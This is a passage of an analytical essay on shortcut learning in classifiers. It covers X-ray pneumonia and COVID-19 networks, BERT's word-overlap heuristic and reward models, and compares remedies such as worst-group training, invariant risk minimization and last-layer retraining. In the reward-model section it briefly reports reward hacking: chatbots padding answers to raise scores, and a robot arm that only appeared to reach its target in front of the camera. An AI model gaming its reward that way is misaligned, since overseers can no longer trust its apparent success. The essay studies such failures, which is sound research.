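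A better-known example, the network that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, was made flawed on purpose. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around that input. To test whether these explanations help people spot a bad classifier, the researchers "trained this bad classifier intentionally", as they write in a passage that Branwen quotes. After seeing the explanations, almost all the participants identified the problem, and their trust in the classifier dropped substantially. By 2017 a blog post was describing the flaw as the network's own mistake. The experiment is evidence about whether explanations help people judge a classifier, but it can't show how often networks learn to rely on backgrounds by accident.

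### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

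| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two together, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within each one. The pooled AUC is higher because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital. The label was positive for 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. In about 73 per cent of random pairs of one positive and one negative image from the pooled data, the positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one is from NIH, so recognizing the hospital is enough to rank the pair correctly. A rule that scored each patient by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861.

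A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with inverted colours, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

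This evidence doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital to predict disease, so the researchers varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. Each new dataset had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new pooled patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on pooled patients and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the fall in AUC could be due to chance, but the large gain on pooled patients clearly did not extend to Indiana.

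This is good evidence that the correlation caused the reliance, but it doesn't show whether simplicity played a part, because all the networks had the same architecture and weight decay (0.0001).

### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. They rebuilt a typical dataset, with 408 positive images collected mostly from figures in scientific publications and 112,120 negative images from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the label perfectly. They built a second dataset with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain,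 though still from separate collections.

Networks trained on either dataset did well on new images from the same dataset and much worse on images from the other. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. A difference between the two tasks could also have caused this, since images chosen for publication probably show clearer signs of disease. To test this, the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

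To find out what the networks were using, the researchers looked at saliency maps, which often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. They then edited images, in one case swapping the markers between a positive image and a negative one. The network's output for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, raising the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. The output for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99 per cent, so the network was also using other features of that image. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

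Some of the other features the classifiers relied on may have been medical. When the researchers trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive, it made the lungs more opaque as well as changing the markers. But they also found that patient position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and that networks could recognize a patient's sex in either dataset. Part of the external score of 0.76 or 0.70 could therefore also come from shortcuts.

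DeGrave and colleagues came closer than Zech's group to testing the effect of simplicity. Because earlier work had found that larger models can be more prone to spurious correlations, they trained two models with less capacity, AlexNet (an older image network) and a logistic regression on 1,024 features from a fixed, pretrained network. The gap did not shrink. They point out that the earlier finding concerned training with reweighted groups, which they did not use. Also, no image in the first dataset contradicted the shortcut, so training did not penalize either small or large models for using it.

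It is unclear how much harm these systems did. Imaging Technology News reported that at least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. DeGrave told the outlet that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals diagnosed the disease with laboratory tests.

### Ink and rulers on skin

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with purple ink before they photograph it. In a 2019 study that Branwen discusses, Winkler and colleagues showed a commercial skin cancer classifier photographs of lesions with and without such marks. The ink raised the predicted probability of cancer. This comparison comes close to directly measuring how much the classifier relied on the ink. Press coverage of Esteva and colleagues' skin cancer classifier described a similar problem with rulers, which dermatologists tend to use only on lesions that worry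 them.

Branwen doubts that either case is a failure. Photographs in the training sets already included ink, and if doctors go on marking worrying lesions, ink is real evidence of cancer. The comparison did not measure accuracy inside and outside the training source, so it doesn't show whether the ink made the classifier worse in practice. The objection is fair, but its force depends on who uses the classifier. A doctor who wants a second opinion gains nothing from a program that detects the doctor's own suspicion, and a mole that a patient photographs at home has no ink on it. Zech and colleagues describe the same difficulty with collapsed lungs. A network may learn to recognize the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. It would then work at any hospital but miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

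Branwen's account mentions no test of simplicity or regularization for either skin classifier.

### Sentences that share their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second. In MNLI, the standard training set, the first sentence usually implies the second if it contains every word of the second. But "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" and does not imply it.

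"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested BERT on 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In half of them, the answer suggested by shared words was wrong. BERT was 84 per cent accurate on new MNLI pairs. On the template pairs, it was at least 95 per cent accurate where shared words suggested the right answer, but where they suggested the wrong one it scored 16, 4 and 16 per cent on three versions of the shortcut. Chance was 50 per cent. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent on a sample of the pairs. Paid online workers averaged 76 per cent and made about as many errors on one kind of pair as on the other, so the difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain BERT's pattern of errors.

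Of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that supported the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, and a network could handle those with another shortcut. That leaves 128 exceptions among 2,286 pairs. By the description-length formula, correcting the overlap rule on those exceptions takes about 700 bits, so a rule for word order would shorten the total description only if it needed fewer than about 700 extra bits. This figure is rough because knowledge of word order might also help with other pairs.

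BERT probably had the knowledge it needed, since other research had found that it could match subjects with their verbs. Yet it scored 0 per cent when the template swapped subject and object. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 template pairs to the training data, BERT classified nearly all the test pairs correctly and did no worse on MNLI. Some of the gain came from memorizing the templates, since results were mixed on sentence types left out of the added data. On a separate set of comparisons written by other researchers, accuracy on examples where shared words were misleading rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short comparisons, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

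They changed the data, not the strength of any penalty. They also compared architectures, and a network that received each sentence as a grammatical tree did slightly better on two versions of the shortcut than one that read the words in order. They take this as a sign that a model's built-in preferences matter, though the trees also gave that network extra information. Sagawa and colleagues came closer to the required experiment when they tested stronger L2 penalties on BERT. The stronger penalties left worst-group accuracy the same or lower. The task was of the same kind, but the spurious feature was negation.

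### Reward models

Developers of chatbots often train a classifier of a different kind, called a reward model. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training minimizes the logistic loss with

m = r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)

The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

Length is an obvious candidate for a spurious feature, because fuller answers are often both better and longer. Even a weak correlation between length and preference could make a length rule worth including. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 comparisons, suppose people chose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time. A rule that predicts the longer answer with 60 per cent confidence saves only 0.029 bits per comparison over an even guess, but the total saving is about 2,900 bits, far more than it takes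 to state the rule. A real reward model also has better evidence available, so this calculation does not show that length would outweigh other features.

The correlation is also unlikely to last once the chatbot trains against the reward model. If extra length raises the score, training makes answers longer, until they are unlike any that people compared. In the tank story the out-of-distribution photographs came from the Pentagon, but here training against the classifier produces the out-of-distribution answers. One can measure how much the reward model relies on length by padding an answer with text that adds nothing and checking whether its score rises. Reliance on style can be measured the same way, for instance by adding headings or a confident tone without changing the content.

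A reward model could score padded answers highly for two reasons, which need different fixes. The raters may have judged well, and the model may have learned to reward length because better answers tended to be longer. Or the raters may have preferred long answers regardless of quality, in which case the model correctly learned what determined the labels. A 2017 robot experiment by Christiano and colleagues, which Branwen lists among examples of faulty rewards, has the same ambiguity. A network trained to predict human ratings supplied the reward, and the robot arm learned to stop between the camera and its target, where it only appeared to have reached the target. If the camera view fooled the raters too, changing the regularization would not have helped.

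Branwen worries more about wrong objectives than about careless data collection, because a better algorithm optimizes a wrong objective more effectively. With a reward model, the two problems are no longer separate, because a bias in the comparisons used to train it becomes an error in the objective.

To test whether a simplicity bias makes reward models favour padded answers, one would train several on the same comparisons with different regularization penalties, then compare how they score those answers.

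### Whether such failures are now unlikely

Branwen argues that a modern image network would probably not repeat the mistake in the tank story. The argument is mainly about average brightness, where it is persuasive, but the supporting reasons are weaker for other shortcuts.

Developers usually normalize images before training, and Branwen expects this to remove differences in overall brightness. It does if they subtract each image's own average, but a common alternative is to subtract the average of the whole dataset, which leaves dark images darker than bright ones. Neither method removes a metal token from the corner of an X-ray. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether a single property of an image could predict its label, using networks that each respond to only one property. Sharpness and contrast each predicted COVID-19 in COVIDx, an early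 public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of the three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive images for DeGrave's Spanish dataset, so a collection can be free of these shortcuts and still create others when someone combines it with images from elsewhere.

Developers also augment their data by training on altered copies of each picture, such as cropped, flipped or brightened versions. This works against a shortcut if the alterations break its connection with the label. Random brightening, for example, would have made the brightness rule less reliable. But developers have to think of the right alteration first, and cropping wouldn't hide which hospital an image came from, because most regions of the image reveal it.

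Branwen's next reason is that a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, has already learned about edges and shapes and should have difficulty unlearning them in favour of brightness. But Zech's and DeGrave's main networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and BERT on a huge amount of text, and they still learned shortcuts. Haynes found that pretraining on ImageNet and then training on small COVID-19 datasets made shortcuts easier to learn. Networks pretrained on other chest X-rays lost significantly less accuracy on new datasets and depended less on areas outside the lungs. Pretraining can therefore help, but whether it does seems to depend a good deal on the data used for it.

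In the X-ray studies, combining data from different sources created the shortcut. Diverse data is supposed to discourage shortcuts, because a trick that works for one camera or one category will fail on many others. But a hospital's identity can't help predict pneumonia when all the X-rays come from that hospital. It became useful when Zech and colleagues added a second hospital with a different rate of pneumonia, and stopped being useful when they made the rates equal. A second source can also teach a network more about pneumonia. Their pooled network had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, 0.815, although this may be luck because there were so few cases there.

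Branwen also expects developers to notice the problem before they deploy a system, because saliency maps would look wrong. This happened with the insects, and DeGrave's team found the markers the same way. But the maps help only if someone makes them, and the groups whose COVID-19 networks DeGrave's team imitated had already published high accuracies.

Branwen questions how common such failures are, asking why people repeat a fifty-year-old fiction if they could name many deployed systems that dataset bias had made entirely useless. In a 2011 comparison that Branwen cites, a classifier trained to find cars in one collection of photographs dropped from 57 to 36 per cent on another, which is bad but well above zero. The X-ray networks likewise all stayed above chance at other hospitals. But "entirely useless" is too strict a test, because a hospital that expected an AUC of 0.99 and got 0.76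 would have a serious problem even though the network still did better than chance.

Branwen also argues that deployed systems tend to correct themselves, because each error can become a counterexample in the next round of training. But someone must first discover the right answer, which may not happen if the program wrongly reports to a doctor that a patient is healthy.

None of these cases came from a random sample of systems, so they cannot show how common shortcuts are. The closest evidence to a rate comes from COVID-19 imaging. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason, and adds that the problem is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular architectures and that more data does not necessarily help. This is a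 summary of earlier research, mostly on networks that are several years old, so it does not provide a failure rate for 2026 models.

### When simplicity is to blame

A shortcut in a trained classifier shows that the data allowed it, but several of these shortcuts can be explained without a simplicity preference. On pooled patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, knowing the hospital makes predictions more accurate, so a learner trained only for accuracy on new patients from those hospitals would use it, even if recognizing the hospital were complicated. The same is true of ink if doctors mark the lesions that turn out to be cancer. These cases resemble the watermark experiment by Marty and colleagues, where more data made the networks rely more on a complex feature of the environment.

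In DeGrave's first dataset, by contrast, the source of an image and the disease predicted the label equally well, so something other than fit must have determined how much the networks used each. It could have been simplicity, but it could also have been the size of the markers in pixels or what the networks had already learned to detect from ImageNet.

Word overlap is the most promising case for a simplicity explanation. BERT used the rule even though it was wrong on 261 training pairs and BERT probably encoded enough grammar to do better. But those pairs made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training set, so a learner with no preference for simple rules might also have been little affected by them.

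An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only the complexity of the spurious feature and keeping its correlation with the label fixed. In the X-ray case, researchers could erase the real markers and add the same artificial marker to every positive image. In a second version, they would choose each positive image's marker from a set of 50 patterns and each negative image's marker from a different 50, all of the same size and contrast. The marker predicts the label perfectly in both versions but takes longer to learn in the second. If swapping markers changed the network's output less in the second version, simplicity would be a good explanation.

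Researchers could instead keep the images fixed and vary the penalty. They would have to measure reliance on the shortcut directly, since a drop in accuracy at another hospital can have other causes. They would also have to match the effective learning rates, because both X-ray groups used a network with batch normalization.

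## Ways to stop the shortcut from winning

When the spurious feature agrees with the label in every training example, a remedy has to add information about which feature matters, or replace the preference for simple rules with one that happens to suit the task. To see why, suppose a second army wanted a program to recognize cloudy weather and collected the same 200 photographs with the same labels. Brightness would be its core feature, and the tanks would be a coincidence. A training procedure that receives only the photographs and labels would give both armies the same rule, so it would fail one of them.

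Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five remedies for image classifiers. They report that only one can work without counterexamples, and it relies on a teacher who can already classify the pictures correctly.

### Supplying counterexamples

The most direct remedy is to photograph tanks in sunshine and empty forest under cloud. With the rule lengths invented earlier (20 bits for brightness and 200 for shape), the shape rule needed about 630 photographs to win when 5 per cent were counterexamples. If half are counterexamples, brightness carries no information about the label. The only alternative to the shape rule is then a list of the labels at 1 bit each, so the shape rule wins after 200 photographs.

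The balance should hold within each source as well as overall. Otherwise a network with enough data may learn to identify the source and use brightness within it, as happened with colour in Marty and colleagues' watermark experiment. In the tank example, each photographer should take pictures for all four groups.

Reweighting gives the existing counterexamples more weight, which can remove the correlation from the weighted data. But it doesn't lengthen the list of exceptions a classifier would have to memorize. Listing 5 exceptions among 100 photographs takes about 26 bits, so the brightness rule and its list together take 46 bits, still far fewer than the 200 for the intended rule. A flexible network can also memorize the exceptions, so reweighting works better with a strong regularization penalty. Adding new counterexamples avoids this weakness because each one makes the list longer.

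Augmentation edits the photographs, for example by randomly brightening them, to create counterexamples to the shortcut. This works even if the original photographs contain none, but it would produce wrong labels for the army that wants to detect clouds.

Training on edited examples can also overcorrect for the shortcut. *BiasEdit* (2026) compared augmentation methods on data with 0, 1 and 5 per cent counterexamples. On three of its four datasets, SelecMix had the highest accuracy on counterexamples but lost substantial accuracy on ordinary ones.

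Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) is the remedy in Delzer and Bender's comparison that needs no counterexamples. It starts from a classifier that may already use a shortcut. A generative model changes each picture slightly until the classifier switches its answer. If a teacher judges that the picture's true class has not changed, the edit must have altered something irrelevant, so CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. For the brightness rule, the generative model would brighten a picture of a tank, the teacher would still see a tank, and CFKD would add the sunny picture to the training set, labelled as a tank.

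In practice the teacher would be a human expert. Delzer and Bender instead used a network they had trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. Bender also appears to be one of CFKD's inventors, so an independent test would be useful.

### Worst-group training

Worst-group training uses a group label for every training example, and its objective is:

minimize over θ: the largest L_g(θ) among the groups g

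where L_g is the average loss in group g. The version by Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight. At every step it raises the weights of groups with high losses and then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. Unlike fixed reweighting, it shifts attention away from a rare group once the network handles that group well.

Classifiers tend to do worse on new data from small groups than on those groups' training data, so Sagawa and colleagues also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. In one of Delzer and Bender's datasets, a rare group has 8 training images and a common one has 392, so the added term is seven times as large for the rare group.

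Worst-group training protects only the groups someone has defined, and only if new members of a group resemble the old ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the rare groups between training and testing. On Waterbirds, where the mix of species changed, most methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a method called PDE slightly outperformed the paper's own method on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7 per cent after the change.

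Group labels are also hard to get. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters maps of the pixels that influenced each decision. This worked well when the spurious feature was background brightness. When the feature was the opacity of a watermark, only 20 per cent of the pictures assigned to one rare group belonged there. When it was a person's gender, the method produced no usable labels.

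Asking a language model to name the spurious feature takes less work, but a poor answer can leave the classifier worse than no correction would. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested this on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with more than one shortcut. Every method that relied on a language model to name the spurious feature did worse than the uncorrected classifier on all four measures.

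### Invariant prediction

Invariant prediction uses environment labels, which record where each example came from, to find features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. Suppose brightness agrees with the label on 95 per cent of one photographer's pictures and 80 per cent of another's. The best log odds for a tank, given a dark picture, are then ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the first photographer and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the second, so no single weight on brightness suits both. A single weight on shape would suit both if an outline detector were right on 99 per cent of each photographer's pictures.

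The best-known method, invariant risk minimization, turns this into a penalty:

Σ_e [ L_e(f) + λ ( dL_e(s·f)/ds at s = 1 )² ]

Here L_e is the loss in environment e, and s multiplies all the scores. If making the scores larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the classifier is not the best one for that environment and incurs a penalty.

The method can fail in at least three ways:

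- If brightness is equally reliable for both photographers, it is as invariant as shape.
- If a network memorizes every training example with high confidence, the losses and their slopes are all close to zero, so the penalty disappears.
- Two spurious features can compensate for each other. Suppose film grain also accompanies the label, independently of brightness, but agrees with it on 80 per cent of the first photographer's pictures and 95 per cent of the second's. The sum of brightness and grain is then equally reliable for both, so it passes the test. It leaves 0.31 bits per label unexplained, compared with 0.47 for an outline detector that is wrong one time in ten, so training would prefer it to that detector.

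EIIL, a related method, infers the environments from a first model's behaviour. Fazla and Hashemi quote a worst-group accuracy of 77.2 per cent for it on Waterbirds, below the 81.2 per cent they got from ordinary training with balanced classes. The results come from different studies, so the gap may not be exact. Delzer and Bender also cite independent benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialized methods.

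### Retraining the last layer

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, which takes much less compute. The last layer of most classifiers computes a linear score w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features from the earlier layers. They train the whole network as usual, freeze φ, and refit only w on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Brightness doesn't predict the label in that set, so it loses its weight if the network has also computed shape.

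This can work well. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) quotes worst-group accuracies of 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 88.3 per cent on CelebA, compared with 91.4 and 88.9 per cent for worst-group training. The paper's own method, which uses neither group labels nor retraining, reached 63.8 and 53.8 per cent, though it used a smaller network on Waterbirds.

Last-layer retraining works, which implies that an ordinarily trained network can contain the core feature but give it too little weight. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, by contrast, networks seemed not to use the complex features at all. Pretraining may explain some of the difference, because networks for Waterbirds are usually pretrained on ImageNet and so have features for recognizing birds before training on Waterbirds. Retraining the last layer can't add the core feature if the earlier layers don't compute it.

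The set used for last-layer retraining also has to be balanced by group. When *ShortcutProbe* (2025) ran last-layer retraining with class labels instead of group labels, the model kept a high average accuracy on CelebA but had a low worst-group accuracy. On text, *UNMASK* (2026) found that retraining only BERT's last layer lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without a matching gain in robustness.

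### Changing what the penalty measures

An L2 penalty makes a faint core feature expensive because using it takes a large weight. Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed as a remedy for gradient starvation, penalizes the size of the network's scores instead:

L(θ) + (λ/2) × average of f(xᵢ)²

With the logistic loss, each example now has a best score, at the m where 1/(1 + e^m) = λm. For λ = 0.1, m is about 1.63. Suppose the tank example, with brightness at ±1 and shape at ±0.1, includes some counterexamples. The only weights that give every photograph its best score are then 0 on brightness and 16.3 on shape, and the large shape weight adds nothing to the penalty. Training could still take many thousands of steps to reach these weights because the shape values are so small.

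Without counterexamples, every pair of weights with w_brightness + 0.1 w_shape = 1.63 does equally well, and gradient descent from zero again relies almost entirely on brightness. The method also assumes that the core feature is reliable. If the outline detector is noisy, the best compromise again puts weight on brightness. If the simple feature is the true one and some examples contradict the complex one, the same calculation favours the simple feature, and the penalty's only harm is to make the scores less confident.

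Another approach penalizes sensitivity to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant, by adding to the loss the squared rate at which the output changes with each marked pixel. In a linear classifier this rate is the pixel's weight, so the method is an L2 penalty on the marked pixels alone. It suits a shortcut such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, but not one such as the weather, because nobody could mark the pixels that reveal it. If the person mistakenly marks a true sign of disease, the penalty also discourages the network from using that sign.

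A method called RR-ClArC extends the idea to features that cover the whole picture. It compares examples of the same class with and without the spurious feature to find the direction in the network's internal features that varies with it, then penalizes sensitivity along that direction. In the two-feature example, this penalizes the brightness weight alone, so shape is the only feature that can fit the labels without a penalty. Finding the direction requires some pictures of the same class in both kinds of weather.

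In 2022, Damien Teney and colleagues proposed training several models on the same data, with a penalty when any two respond to changes in the input in the same way. The penalty is based on the dot product of the models' gradients, so for two linear tank classifiers with weights w and v, it is zero if w·v = 0. Brightness alone, (1, 0), and shape alone, (0, 10), meet this condition. The pair (0.5, 5) and (1.01, −0.101) also meets it and fits every training photograph, but neither classifier recognizes a tank in sunshine. The penalty makes it more likely that one model uses the core feature, but doesn't guarantee it.

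Every model fits the original photographs, so someone then has to choose one using new photographs, though a modest number can be enough. By the formula for a finite class of rules, if one of 64 models correctly classifies all 36 photographs in a random sample from the new source, its error there is below 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This approach also works when the simple feature is the true one, provided that one of the models still uses it.

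### The memorization-guided method

Fazla and Hashemi proposed a method in June 2026 that uses no group labels. It assumes that networks learn the spurious feature first. A first network trains for a tenth of the usual time, and after each pass over the data the procedure gives an example with loss ℓ the weight

exp(−ℓ / median loss)

Easy examples therefore count more and more, which makes the network rely more on the shortcut. A second network then trains with the first network's log probabilities added to its own scores. If the first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the second learns little from that example. If that probability is 0.01, the example starts with 99 times as much influence, so the second network learns mainly what the first one missed.

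The method scores each example by its average loss over the course of training, once for each network. This average takes less compute than the measure of memorization it replaces, which compares how often a model classifies an example correctly when it has and has not trained on that example. Examples with a high loss in the first network are probably counterexamples. The method keeps these first, fills the remaining places with examples that were easier for the first network, and trains an ordinary network on the selected examples.

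The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. MetaShift shows cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and UrbanCars-B is a version of UrbanCars whose only spurious feature is the background. The last two rows use 10 per cent of the training data. Fazla and Hashemi took the Waterbirds and Colored MNIST figures for worst-group training and last-layer retraining from earlier papers.

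| Method | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, classes balanced | 81.2 (98.0) | 56.6 (76.0) | 73.2 (87.3) | 66.0 (83.3) |
| Groups reweighted equally | 90.0 (98.2) | 81.5 (91.8) | 75.7 (88.5) | 74.5 (87.2) |
| Worst-group training | 91.4 (93.5) | 58.7 (76.6) | 74.1 (87.6) | 71.3 (85.6) |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.1 (96.7) | 74.2 (93.7) | 75.2 (95.2) | 77.5 (81.0) |
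| Random subset, rare groups first | 92.7 (93.7) | 71.7 (87.6) | 70.1 (81.1) | 84.0 (86.6) |
| Memorization-guided subset | 91.9 (92.8) | 83.4 (91.8) | 79.4 (85.0) | 84.3 (86.9) |

On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 10.8 points but lowered average accuracy by 5.1 points. Keeping 20 per cent of the data gave 90.6 per cent worst-group accuracy and 96.7 per cent average accuracy, a much better trade-off for most purposes. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 points on MetaShift and rose on the other two datasets.

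Much of the gain probably comes from removing the correlation. Waterbirds has 240 counterexamples among 4,795 training images, so a subset with a tenth of the images and all the counterexamples would be half counterexamples. The random subset, which used true group labels to do this, did about as well on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B. On Colored MNIST, where counterexamples are 0.5 per cent of the data, the memorization-guided subset was clearly better.

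The method's assumption fails if the simple feature is the true one. The first network then learns that feature, and the examples with the highest losses, which the method would keep first, are likely to include mislabelled or unusual ones.

### Results with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender made the problem harder by using only 800 training and 200 validation images for most datasets. In the symmetric versions, 2 per cent of each class were counterexamples, so each rare group had only 8 training images. In the asymmetric versions, only one group was rare. Their networks started from random weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images, in per cent, for some of their datasets. Methods that need group labels received the true ones.

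| Dataset and spurious feature | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Worst-group training | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling faces, watermark (symmetric) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair, gender (symmetric) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital colour (asymmetric) | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
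| Ovarian follicles, size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

CFKD was the most consistent method, though it slightly reduced performance on the worst group in the tissue images. The main measure averages performance across the four groups with equal weight, and CFKD raised it from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent on the symmetric squares. This average doesn't show how much a correction reduces performance on data with the original mixture, where the common groups dominate.

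The comparison put two of the methods at a disadvantage. Worst-group training was applied to an already trained network, rather than from the start as usual. Last-layer retraining reused training images instead of the usual fresh examples. Most of the networks already classified those images perfectly, so the loss on them was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. On the follicle images, the network still made mistakes on the 93 images per group used for retraining, and last-layer retraining had the best worst-group accuracy of all the methods.

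### Group labels in the choice of settings

A method that trains without group labels may still use them to choose its penalty strength or stopping point. This happened in many of the published tests.

| Method | Information used in training | Information used to choose settings |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group training | Group label of every example | Group labels on validation data |
| Last-layer retraining | A small group-balanced set | Group labels on validation data |
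| RR-ClArC | Labels for the spurious feature | Group labels on validation data |
| Just Train Twice (trains again with more weight on a first model's errors) | None | Group labels on validation data |
| CFKD | A teacher's judgement of edited pictures | How often the teacher agrees with the classifier |
| Memorization-guided | None | None directly; settings taken from earlier studies |

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports choosing the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods meant to work without group labels. Sources also disagree about EIIL. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists it among the methods that use group labels on validation data, while Fazla and Hashemi mark it as using none.

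Fazla and Hashemi did no tuning of their own, though they set one threshold differently for Colored MNIST. However, the earlier studies may have used group labels to choose their settings. Of the five shares of data that Fazla and Hashemi tried keeping, 10 per cent gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 20 per cent on Colored MNIST and 40 per cent on MetaShift, so a user without group labels would not know which to pick.

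*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy as a substitute when group labels are missing. This can reveal a shortcut that hurts one class much more than the other, but it can miss one that hurts both equally. For example, if 5 per cent of the tank pictures and 5 per cent of the empty ones are counterexamples, the brightness rule still has a worst-class accuracy of 95 per cent.

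Training with the penalties on scores or on marked pixels doesn't require group labels, but someone still has to choose λ. Held-out photographs can't show which value reduces reliance on brightness unless they include counterexamples.

### A testing procedure

A designer can first list the features that might correlate with the label, such as the camera, the hospital, the background or the length of a text, and then measure how much the classifier relies on each one by shuffling or replacing it in held-out examples. It also helps to shuffle related features together. If a hospital's token and its image contrast both identify the hospital, a network may lose little accuracy when only one of them changes.

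The next step is to test on data from another source and report accuracy for each group. On Delzer and Bender's symmetric squares, the uncorrected network had 97.5 per cent accuracy on validation images from the original source but 51.1 per cent on a balanced test set. The test also needs enough examples of the rare groups. Most of their validation sets had only two images in each rare group, and a classifier that is right 70 per cent of the time on such a group would get both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent. With 100 images from the group, the standard error of its measured accuracy would be below 5 percentage points.

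Finally, the designer should choose λ on data from another source and set some of that data aside for the final test. The table gives the mean squared error for the earlier ridge example, with a noisy outline detector and unlimited data, and shows how changing the source can change the choice of λ.

| λ | Same source | Source where weather and tanks are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.108 | 0.631 |
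| 0.45 | 0.138 | 0.558 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.578 |

Tuning λ on held-out data from the original source would give λ = 0, and tuning it on held-out data from the other source would give about 0.45. The larger λ also raises the average score of a tank in sunshine from just below zero to just above zero.

The choice of test data does not always change the best λ. In the example with 400 pairs of features and 2,000 training examples, the best λ is about 0.10 for both kinds of test data. Testing on the second kind would still show that the error beyond the unavoidable noise is about 0.32, compared with 0.09 on the first.

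Tuning λ also has a limited effect. In the table, the best value reduces the error on the other source from 0.631 to 0.558. Training on photographs in which weather and tanks are unrelated would reduce it to 0.20 with no regularization penalty.
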